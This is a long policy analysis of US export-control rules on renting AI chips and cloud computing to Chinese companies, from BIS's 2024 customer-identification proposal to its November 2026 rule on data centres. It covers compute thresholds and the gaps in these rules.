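Several conditions made such a broad step unlikely. The Secretary would have had to consult the Defense, State, Treasury and Justice departments, among others, and weigh the harm to legitimate business and to American providers' competitive position. Each measure would have lapsed after 365 days unless extended. BIS was also inconsistent about when a measure would take effect. In explaining the proposal, it said decisions would take effect 30 days after publication, but its draft regulation gave providers at least 180 days before they had to act.

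IEEPA set the penalties. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For a lease as large as Tencent's $7 billion deal with Oracle, the maximum would be $14 billion, although no agency is likely to seek close to that for filing a form late. Wilful violations were crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

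### The report on a training run

A provider would have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for hacking. This duty would have depended on the provider's knowledge. BIS defined knowledge much as it does in export control, and a provider that deliberately avoided finding out would have counted as knowing.

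BIS gave examples of transactions that would qualify. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train such a model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service, with reason to believe the recipient will use them for a large training run. In a third, the model is too small to report when training begins, but the duty to report starts if changes to the training procedure mean that it will qualify or new evidence about its abilities shows that it will.

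The provider would have had to file a report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have had 15 days to report to its American provider, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. BIS could then have asked for more information, due within another 15 days.

Besides identifying the customer, the report would have included:

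- an estimate of the number of operations in the training run;
- its expected start and end dates;
- information about training practices, including the type of AI chip;
- how the customer stored and protected the model weights;
- any security incidents in the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code.

Because the deadline was counted from the transaction, BIS would often have learned of a training run before it ended, and sometimes before it began. But the proposal gave BIS no specific power to stop a run based on a report. BIS could have recommended precautions to the provider, or opened a review under a separate set of rules on foreign technology in American communications networks.

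BIS estimated that each report would take a provider about 20 minutes, which seems far too low. A provider can look up the customer's address and chips in its own records, but only the customer knows its security history and how it will store the weights. The provider would have had to ask the customer, with little way to check the answers.

### Which models were large enough

BIS never settled which models would trigger a report. Under its definition, a model had to have capabilities that could help with hacking, such as finding software vulnerabilities, writing deceptive messages or controlling an attack remotely. It also had to meet technical conditions that BIS would publish later and update as the technology changed. Nobody can test a model's abilities before training it, so in practice whether a model had to be reported would have depended on the technical conditions.

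Order 14110 set a temporary test, to be used until the Commerce Department set its own. A model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster of machines in a single data centre, linked by fast networking and theoretically capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

The size of these numbers becomes clearer with a simple calculation:

**Operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds**

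The table applies it to the example Shanghai company with a thousand A100s and to the two Nscale deals for which the number and type of chips are known. The figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, with the chips assumed to run at 40% of their theoretical peak, a reasonable rate for a large training run.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 A100s | 2.5 years | 25 years |
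| 2,304 B200s (ByteDance, Norway) | 8 weeks | 18 months |
| 6,000 GB300s (Tencent, Indonesia, planned) | 19 days | 6 months |

Tencent could therefore reach 10²⁶ operations in Indonesia within a practical length of time, but a run there would not have met the other half of the temporary test, a speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed at 16-bit precision takes about 40,000 GB300s, and Tencent's Indonesian cluster would have 6,000. The 100,000 chips in Tencent's Oracle lease might reach it in total, depending on their type, but they are spread across many sites, and the test counted only machines in one data centre.

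Recent evidence suggests that 10²⁶ operations is also too high a threshold to cover many of the most capable models. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published data on the training of its Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These counts include the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A foreign company as efficient as Anthropic could therefore have trained a model close to the frontier on an American cloud without triggering a report.

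Vladimir Nesov, another participant in that discussion, pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covered only "most" models. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, believes the company gets more from its computing power than its competitors do, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, a less efficient company might need more than 10²⁶ operations to build an equally capable model, and its provider would then have had to report it.

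McCandlish also warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models if used on its own. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for rules on large AI developers. The European Union's AI Act already uses that number to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. An agency could manage that many reports, especially as the proposal would have counted only foreign customers of American providers. On the table's assumptions, ByteDance's chips in Norway could reach 10²⁵ operations in about two months.

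Even with a lower threshold, BIS would still have to decide which computing power to count. It suggested that its technical conditions might refer to the computing power used to *pre-train* a model, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. That made sense at the time, because pre-training made up 90–99% of the computing power used in training when European officials drafted the AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*. Developers now rely much more on later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores.

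A measure of pre-training alone can miss later gains in capability. In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A company could also skip pre-training by starting with a model whose weights are public, and rent chips only for the later stages. BIS's definition of "training" was broad enough to cover this, since it included any process by which a model learns from data, but a threshold based on pre-training alone would not have covered it.

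The AI governance paper *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators update such thresholds over time and combine them with other measures. BIS had planned for updates, and could have changed the technical conditions by publishing an interpretation instead of proposing a new rule. Combining thresholds with other measures is harder for a cloud provider, which can count chips and hours but usually cannot test its customer's model.

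### Could a provider detect a training run?

The 2024 proposal did not require cloud providers to look at their customers' data, which many providers promise not to do. It called for providers to describe their tools for detecting large training runs but set no minimum standard for those tools.

A provider's billing records show how many chips a customer has rented, of what type and for how long, which is enough to calculate the most computing the customer could have done. The provider can then ignore customers whose maximum falls well below the threshold. Very few customers rent thousands of advanced chips for months, so this step alone would leave a short list.

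Telling what the remaining customers are doing is harder, because a company could use the same chips to train a model or to run a finished one for millions of users. The two tend to differ in power use and network traffic, which a provider can measure without opening a customer's files. In conventional pre-training, thousands of chips work in step on a single job for weeks. They exchange large amounts of data with one another, and their power use stays fairly steady apart from interruptions. A chatbot service exchanges more of its data with outside users, and its load rises and falls with the time of day.

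This method works less well for newer ways of training. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks. This looks similar to running the model for users, as does generating synthetic training data, so a provider might reasonably conclude that its customer was running a chatbot. Epoch AI lists both synthetic data and reasoning training among the techniques that now use significant computing power and that regulators often fail to count.

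A customer could also divide the work by pre-training a model with one provider and finishing it with another, or by opening accounts in the names of several subsidiaries. If each part stayed below the threshold, no provider would have had anything to report. The identification records might have helped to connect accounts with the same owners at one provider, but BIS did not propose to collect every customer's records in a central database to compare them across providers.

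For the largest contracts, asking the customer may be the most practical method. A provider leasing out a cluster worth hundreds of millions of dollars can require the customer to state what it will be used for, and can compare the answer with the bills and network traffic. A customer that lied would risk losing the cluster in the middle of a run. BIS's definition of knowledge would also have discouraged providers from deliberately not asking. BIS did not specify how much evidence would amount to knowledge. It invited suggestions for "red flags" that would create a presumption that a customer was training a large model, but proposed none.

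### The cost, and customers who could go elsewhere

Critics mainly questioned whether the rule would achieve enough to justify its burden. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds, but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that several deficiencies would make the proposed solutions ineffective.

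BIS said it could not put a monetary value on the benefits. It estimated the cost at between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide because BIS based the lower figure on 25 affected providers and the upper one on those providers plus all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which do not resell cloud computing. BIS also assumed that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, at $39 each. That number of accounts looks low for the four companies that BIS believed dominated the market. A provider with 100,000 new foreign accounts a year would spend about $3.9 million on the checks, still a modest sum for a company of that size. Smaller resellers would have found the fixed costs of writing and updating a programme harder to bear, and BIS proposed to let them adopt the programme of the provider whose services they sold.

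Commenters also worried that collecting personal details from European customers would conflict with the European Union's data protection law. BIS replied that the law either did not protect the information BIS wanted or contained exemptions that would apply.

More seriously, customers could avoid the rule by choosing a provider from another country. Commenters warned in 2021 that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign companies. BIS answered that the Secretary would have to consider the competitive harm before imposing such a measure. That answer does not address the identity checks and training reports, which would have applied to American providers all the time.

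In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations. However, they recommended that BIS delay the reporting requirement for training runs until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. The later deals with Nscale and Megaspeed support their caution. If only American providers had had to report, a Chinese company that wanted to keep a training run confidential would have had a good reason to rent from foreign operators like these.

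One argument for starting without the allies is that American companies run much of the world's cloud computing. A working system would also have given BIS an example to show other governments, and the reports would have helped it judge whether the problem was as large as officials feared. But a low number of reports would have been hard to interpret, since it could have meant either that few foreign companies were training large models or that they were training them elsewhere.

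### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked Order 14110. Because the rule was only proposed, providers had no duty under it to verify customers or report training runs.

The revocation of Order 14110 removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the checks on resellers' customers, but not behind the other customer-identification rules, which rested on Order 13984. The draft regulation cites IEEPA and Order 13984 as legal authorities but not Order 14110, so BIS might have tried to keep the reports on that basis. The argument would have been weak, because Order 13984 deals with identifying customers and stopping hackers and does not mention training AI models.

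The ordinary identity checks and the special measures rest on Order 13984, which Trump had signed. It was still in place on 16 January 2025, four days before he returned to office, when President Biden listed it in the White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025) among the orders that had amended the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, first declared in 2015. Trump's revocation of Order 14110 did not revoke Order 13984. The order depends on that emergency, which lapses, along with the IEEPA powers it supports, unless the president renews it every year. It is uncertain whether Order 13984 still stands in December 2026, and whether BIS has formally withdrawn the proposal or left it pending.

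Even if Order 13984 stands, it does not require BIS to finalize the proposed rule. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce only to propose regulations, which the Secretary did in January 2024. A future administration could revive the identity checks by finalizing that rule, but it would probably need a new order or a new law to require reports on training runs.

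## Controls that touched rented computing power before November 2026

BIS never finalized its 2024 proposal, but it had other ways to restrict some rentals of AI chips. Americans already needed a licence to help knowingly with certain weapons or with foreign military intelligence, even if they supplied only a service. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have kept most foreign companies from training the largest models on rented chips, but it abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply. Ordinary commercial rentals to Chinese companies remained lawful.

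### Knowingly helping with weapons or military intelligence

The oldest of these controls covers services that help to make missiles or chemical or biological weapons. BIS preserved it in its 2009 opinion on cloud computing. The control can apply to services because ECRA lets the government regulate some activities of "US persons" as well as the movement of items. Those activities include the work of an American engineer at a data centre in Malaysia. In 2021 BIS extended the control to support for military-intelligence organisations in China and several other countries.

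The control depends on what the provider knows, and it does not cover foreign companies such as Nscale and Megaspeed unless Americans take part. BIS could still require a licence for the chips themselves if the exporter knew of such a use when it shipped them.

Military intelligence is also much narrower than military use, covering the intelligence and reconnaissance branches of a country's armed forces. When BIS restricted chip exports in 2022, its concerns included AI for military planning, logistics and autonomous systems. But training a logistics model for the Chinese army would not by itself have triggered the control on services.

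### The AI Diffusion Rule's conditions on cloud operators

BIS tried a much broader control in the last week of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on 15 January 2025 and extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips, those in 3A090.a, to every country. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

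A buyer's access to chips would have depended on where it was based. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Norway and Japan, could have used a licence exception. The strict rules for Group D:5 and Macau stayed the same. Most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, would each have been limited to 790 million TPP of licensed chips up to the end of 2027, or about 158,000 A100s. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the roughly 18,000 that Megaspeed ordered for Malaysia would have used 36% of that country's limit. An operator could have obtained more by becoming a "validated end user", a status BIS would have granted after examining the operator's security, ownership and foreign ties.

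BIS attached conditions on renting to both routes. To use the licence exception, the owner of the chips had to certify that it would not, without permission, rent them to any company based outside the favoured group for training models with 10²⁶ operations or more, with some exceptions. Nscale would have had to make this promise for its data centre in Norway, and it would have applied to ByteDance. The promise would have changed little, because ByteDance's 2,304 chips would need about 18 months to reach 10²⁶ operations, and ByteDance could still have used them to train smaller models or run finished ones.

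BIS worded this condition in two ways. The regulation prohibited access "for training" such models, while the explanation published with it referred to access "sufficient to train" them. Under the second wording, a lease as large as Tencent's reported one from Oracle, which covers about 100,000 chips, could have broken the promise even if Tencent only ran chatbots on it.

Validated end users faced a similar ban on training such a model "in whole or in part", so a customer could not have escaped it by splitting one training run between several providers. However, each provider would still have had to find out what the others were doing. Validated operators outside the favoured group would also have had to give BIS a list of their customers twice a year. They could still have rented out chips for running models and offered models through an API. BIS said it would restrict those services only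 if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing power in the United States.

These conditions would not have applied to small purchases. Under another exception, a buyer outside Group D:5 and Macau could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s. That exception did not restrict renting, apart from the existing bans on weapons work and other prohibited uses. The gap was modest, since 1,700 H200s running at 40% of their peak speed would need almost five years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

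For providers in the United States, BIS added a "red flag", a warning sign that obliges a company to make enquiries. A provider helping to train one of the largest models for a company from outside the favoured group, or for its American subsidiary, had to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. The 2009 opinion had not required providers to ask. If the customer did intend to export it, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise the provider risked aiding a violation.

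### Treating a trained model as a controlled item

The rule's most original answer to the rental problem was a new classification, 4E091, which BIS created for the weights of the most advanced "closed" models, those whose developers have not published the weights. Even if renting a chip counted as a service, the weights trained on it would be an item, and sending them abroad would be an export.

BIS covered models trained outside the United States with a new foreign direct product rule, the kind of rule it already used for chips made in Taiwan with American tools. Under the new rule, the controlled chips counted as a "major component" of a plant and the model as the plant's product. If Tencent had trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in Indonesia, it would have needed a licence to send the weights to Shenzhen, and BIS would have presumed that the licence should be denied.

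Several limits determined which models 4E091 covered:

- A model qualified at 10²⁶ training operations. BIS counted fine-tuning and other later training as well as pre-training, which avoided one weakness of its 2024 proposal.
- Published weights were exempt. So were models built on published weights, if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.
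- A closed model was also exempt if its training took fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on common benchmarks.

The last of these exemptions would raise the threshold as published models improved. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. It chose 10²⁶ because weights from smaller training runs were already stored around the world, and it expected the next generation of models to be significantly more dangerous. Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models cast doubt on that choice and on the same number in Order 14110.

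The exemption for published weights gave Chinese companies a lawful way around the control. A company could train a model abroad, publish the weights and then download them in China. Alibaba and other Chinese developers often publish their models anyway, but a company that wanted to keep its best model secret could not have done so while using the exemption. The control would also have been hard to enforce, because a customer can copy weights to China over an ordinary internet connection, leaving customs officers no shipment to inspect as they would have with chips.

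BIS deliberately did not restrict American model APIs. It wanted the weights of the best models, and the clusters needed to train them, to stay in secure locations while people elsewhere used those models over a network. It considered a foreign customer with an API account much less dangerous than one with a copy of the weights, partly because someone with the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards.

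### May 2025: BIS drops the rule and warns cloud providers

On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The Commerce Department promised to rescind the rule formally and replace it.

On the same day, BIS (2025) published a two-page policy statement on using advanced chips to train AI models, describing it as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It named three activities that might need a licence when the model was for a company headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau:

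- shipping chips to a cloud provider that would use them to train the model;
- changing the end use or end user of chips the provider already had, so that they would be used to train it;
- providing support or services for the training, if the person doing so was a US person.

All three applied only if the company also knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that knew ByteDance was training a model therefore met this condition only if it also knew that ByteDance, or whoever received the model, would use it for one of those purposes. The statement did not cover running a finished model.

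The second activity was the most important legally. It established that a change in how a data centre used its chips could be an in-country transfer even if the chips stayed in their racks, a question the 2009 and 2014 opinions had left open. At the time, this applied only to weapons and military intelligence, but the reasoning did not logically depend on either.

The statement was guidance and created no new legal duty. But Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* argued that it and the other documents BIS released that day set new standards for what companies should know and check. BIS warned companies against "self-blinding", or avoiding information that would show they needed a licence. It also said it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if they had broken no rule.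 That threat could matter more than a fine to an operator like Nscale or Megaspeed, which needs a steady supply of American chips.

### January 2026: screening remote users inside China

Starting on 15 January 2026, a rule allowed BIS to consider applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, but only if the exporter provided information about who would use the chips remotely.

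The exporter had to confirm that nobody on the Entity List, and no military or military-intelligence user, would have remote access. It had to give BIS a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures and list any intended rental customers located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela. If the buyer was a cloud provider, the exporter also had to verify promises that the buyer and its customers would not pass weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application without BIS's permission, and would not give a barred user remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

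That last promise covers the use of models as well as chip rental. If Alibaba bought H200s for its cloud business under such a licence and trained a chatbot on them, it would have to keep Chinese military users off both the chips and the chatbot, which would be very difficult if the chatbot were a free public service. BIS reserved the right to check the exporter's statements by any method it thought appropriate, but much of the information would come from the Chinese buyer.

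These conditions made the rules on renting out chips stricter in China than abroad. A Chinese cloud provider with licensed H200s had to turn away companies on the Entity List, while an operator in Malaysia could generally rent H200s to them. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so Alibaba had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for its own data centre in Singapore. Renting H200s in Singapore from another company was much easier than getting a licence for them there.

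### A worldwide permit rule, drafted and withdrawn

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule. The draft would have required US permission for virtually all AI chip exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026).

Larger orders would have faced stricter checks, according to a summary of Bloomberg's account by TrendForce, a market research firm. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300 chips would have had a fairly simple review. If one company wanted more than 200,000 in a single country, that country's government would have had to take part, make security commitments and invest in American AI infrastructure. Tencent's planned 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia would have exceeded the limit for the simple review but been far below the upper threshold.

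Requiring a permit for every large shipment would have let BIS set conditions on whom the buyer could rent to, as it had just done for China. But the Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule on 13 March without giving a reason. Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, called this the administration's latest retreat in its efforts to replace the Biden framework. An official told Bloomberg that the discussions had been preliminary (*US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

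### A rule still in force that nobody enforced

The Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations because nothing had replaced it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the 2025 announcement should have gone to Congress first. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to both houses before the rule can take effect.

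GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, concluded that it should have. The Commerce Department argued that the announcement was only a first step towards rescinding the rule and told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final. But it considered the order not to enforce the rule a final decision and a rule in its own right, because the order applied to everyone, had no end date and was not part of any consultation. The Diffusion Rule was therefore still legally in effect.

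GAO cannot make BIS enforce the Diffusion Rule, and BIS did not start enforcing it. GAO's decision mainly created uncertainty about past conduct. Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, although companies could argue that they relied on the announcement. It also pointed to General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in or using an item that one knows was exported unlawfully. On a strict reading, an operator that had imported chips without a licence required by the Diffusion Rule could commit a further violation by renting them out. BIS ended this uncertainty for future transactions when it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

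Leaving the rule in place had also confused exporters about the headquarters test. The Diffusion Rule had narrowed the separate headquarters provision to weaker chips, because the new worldwide requirement would cover the stronger ones. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, an exporter could argue that no rule barred it from selling Nvidia's best chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that the gap might have lasted 18 months and that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether it had ever existed. BIS's January 2026 rule kept the presumption of denial for such sales, which suggests that the agency thought the headquarters test still applied.

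### What a Chinese company could rent in October 2026

By October 2026, the Shanghai company that wanted a thousand A100s in 2024 could have rented much better chips on almost the same terms. The table covers cases in which the chips reached the data centre lawfully and no Treasury sanctions applied.

| What the company wanted to do | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rent chips in the United States or a third country to run a finished model | No licence needed |
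| Rent them to train a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations | No licence needed |
| Train a larger closed model on them and send the weights to China | Licence generally needed under the Diffusion Rule, which BIS was not enforcing |
| Train a model that the provider knew was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction | Licence needed in the cases BIS described in May 2025 |
| Rent H200s from a Chinese cloud provider that had imported them under the January 2026 policy | Allowed if the exporter had named the company to BIS and it was not a barred user |
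| Buy advanced chips for a subsidiary abroad | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

Renting gave the company access to chips it had little chance of buying. A GB300 has a TPP of at least 40,000, nearly twice the limit in the January 2026 policy. BIS would have presumed denial of a license to ship a GB300 to Shanghai, but the company could rent thousands of them in Indonesia.

The rules BIS was enforcing did not limit how many chips one customer could rent abroad. They also did not require an operator to report a Chinese customer to the US government, unless the operator had agreed to do so in return for a licence.

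## The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies

On 19 November 2026, BIS began to require licences for commercial rentals that previously needed none. A company that ships advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to companies based in Group D:5 or Macau. An operator that already has its chips needs a licence before it starts renting them to such companies on that scale. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than Chinese companies have been renting. However, the rule does not appear to cover chips inside the United States, so an American provider can probably still rent an unlimited number of those chips to a Chinese company.

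BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) noted that BIS relied on ECRA to skip the usual advance notice and comment. The same statute exempts export rules from most of the ordinary grounds for challenging an agency in court, so companies that want changes will mostly have to ask for them in comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

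### When a supplier or operator needs a licence

The central provision, a new § 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the party doing so has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent is headquartered there, so Spring, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore, is Chinese for this purpose. The operator's nationality makes no difference. The new control is aimed at data centres in other countries with customers from the embargoed ones. Exporters already needed licences to ship chips to the embargoed countries themselves, although CyberScoop described the new restrictions as applying to data centres there.

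If Nscale, the British operator, orders several thousand GB300s for Indonesia and the server maker knows that Tencent will rent them, the server maker must get a licence before shipping. If Nscale instead buys the chips for European customers and leases them to Tencent a year later, the server maker has done nothing wrong, but Nscale needs a licence even though the chips have not moved, because BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale, so a company that bought the data centre from Nscale would also need a licence to lease the chips to Tencent.

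BIS had used this reasoning in May 2025, when it said that a change in how a data centre used its chips could require a licence, but only for work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The November rule extends the same reasoning to ordinary business.

The control covers both tiers of AI chips under 3A090 and the servers under 4A090, along with related software and technology. It also covers products that contain these chips but that BIS lists under another classification, such as encryption equipment. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

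BIS also closed off the *de minimis* exemption, which covers foreign-made products with little American content. Otherwise, a foreign manufacturer might have argued that a large computer system with only a few American chips fell outside the EAR. Under § 744.24, the chips remain controlled even after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign product. A reseller cannot rely on the exemption if anyone in the supply chain knows about the restricted use.

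BIS will review applications case by case, whereas a presumption of denial applies when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary tries to buy the same chips. Tencent would therefore still have a better chance of renting GB300s in Indonesia than of buying them for its own data centre there. Case-by-case review also lets officials approve a rental with conditions, as they can for H200 sales to China.

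### Finding out who the customer is

BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including checking whether anyone in Group D:5 or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. In practice, overseas data centres that serve companies from these countries will have to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report.

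These checks resemble the ones that BIS proposed for American cloud providers in 2024, but they focus on more useful information. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to record the individuals who owned a customer, so the record for a ByteDance subsidiary might not have named ByteDance. Under the new rule, the ultimate parent company is the deciding factor.

The rule also covers "indirect" access. If a Singaporean reseller rents chips from a Malaysian operator and sublets them to Alibaba, the operator cannot record its customer as Singaporean once it knows about the sublease. If Alibaba rents chips for its cloud business and sublets them to a German retailer, the operator is still supplying a Chinese company.

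Operators must check who owns and controls a customer, but whether they need a licence depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singapore company with several Chinese shareholders does not automatically count as Chinese. A start-up that moved from Beijing to Singapore, and put its parent company there too, might fall outside the rule even if its founders and engineers remained in China. An operator would have to look at where the company's managers work, and it could easily get this wrong.

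An operator that makes serious enquiries but is deceived by a well-constructed shell company may not have the "knowledge" that triggers § 744.24. This gives Chinese customers a reason to hide their identity from operators. Before November they had little need to, because renting openly was generally lawful.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 758 chips.

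To find out what a customer could do with that much computing power, divide the threshold by 16 to convert it back into operations per second:

**12,000,000 trillion ÷ 16 = 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at peak**

Chips can't sustain their peak speed. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, the customer gets 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. Training DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size would take 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Order 14110 and the Diffusion Rule, would take more than ten years.

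The table repeats the calculation for other chips, using Nvidia's published speeds and the same 40% assumption.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Time for 3 × 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 3.8 months | 10.6 years |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 3.8 months | 10.6 years |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 3.8 months | 10.6 years |
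| GB300 | 60,000 | 201 | 5.7 months | 16 years |

The times are the same for the first three rows because TPP adjusts for the speed of each chip. The GB300 is an exception because it is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic. BIS uses the highest TPP that a chip achieves at any bit length, so it counts the GB300 as 60,000, although the chip's 16-bit speed alone would give 40,000. A customer training in 16-bit arithmetic therefore gets less computing power from enough GB300s to reach the threshold than from enough of the other chips. Those GB300s fit into three server racks.

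A developer could shorten these times by using lower precision. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the chips' peak speed and could cut the smaller run to about two months, although some training steps still need higher precision and the chips may run further below their peak. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of V3's training and still needed about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The same training would take 758 chips five months, so the estimate of just under four months is somewhat optimistic but of the right order of magnitude.

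DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million. Under the new rule, an operator abroad would need a licence to rent that cluster to DeepSeek, but not to rent DeepSeek a third as many chips for three times as long. The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can have at once, but not the total it can use over time. A customer could therefore get around it by training a model of V3's size more slowly, though a run of 10²⁶ operations would take too long.

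The threshold is also too high to stop a Chinese company from running a model that is already trained. A single server with eight H100s can run many large models, and a customer could have more than 90 such servers without reaching 12,000,000 TPP. That is plenty for a military laboratory to use a published model, or for a company to fine-tune one.

The threshold is low by commercial standards. A customer just below it would spend about $19 million a year, at the standard H100 rate of about $2.80 per chip per hour implied by Downing's analysis of Tencent's lease. Tencent's reported deal with Oracle is worth $1.4 billion a year. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries import more than twice the threshold's computing power every year without an individual licence.

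The November rule measures capacity instead of training runs, which solves one problem with the 2024 proposal. That proposal would have required a cloud provider to work out whether its customer was training a large model, which can look much like running one. An operator can usually tell whether it has crossed the November rule's threshold by counting the chips it has allotted to Chinese customers.

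### One customer or all of them together

BIS's explanation of the rule is inconsistent about whose chips an operator must count. The background section refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau, while the summary refers to "companies". Morrison Foerster also uses the plural, while *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular.

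The difference matters for an operator with ten unrelated Chinese customers that each rent 500 H100s. Each customer has about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Together they have 79 million, more than six times the threshold.

Counting each customer separately fits the aim of the rule better, since ten unrelated companies with 500 chips each cannot train the kind of model that one company could train with 5,000. But it would make the rule easy to avoid, because a large Chinese group could have ten subsidiaries sign ten leases, which the operator could prevent only by treating them as one customer. The word "an" does not settle the question, because American lawyers commonly read a singular noun in legislation as including the plural. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator will count all its customers from Group D:5 and Macau together. Morrison Foerster named the threshold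 and the method of adding up computing power as key issues on which companies should consider commenting.

To cover operators that spread a customer over several buildings, BIS applied the threshold to groups of "linked data centres" as well as to single data centres. Linked data centres are sites that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and the link can be purely digital. Large cloud providers commonly run their sites this way, so much of a provider's network could count as one data centre. Tencent's lease from Oracle covers many sites in Southeast Asia, and the total that counts towards the threshold may depend on how Oracle has connected them.

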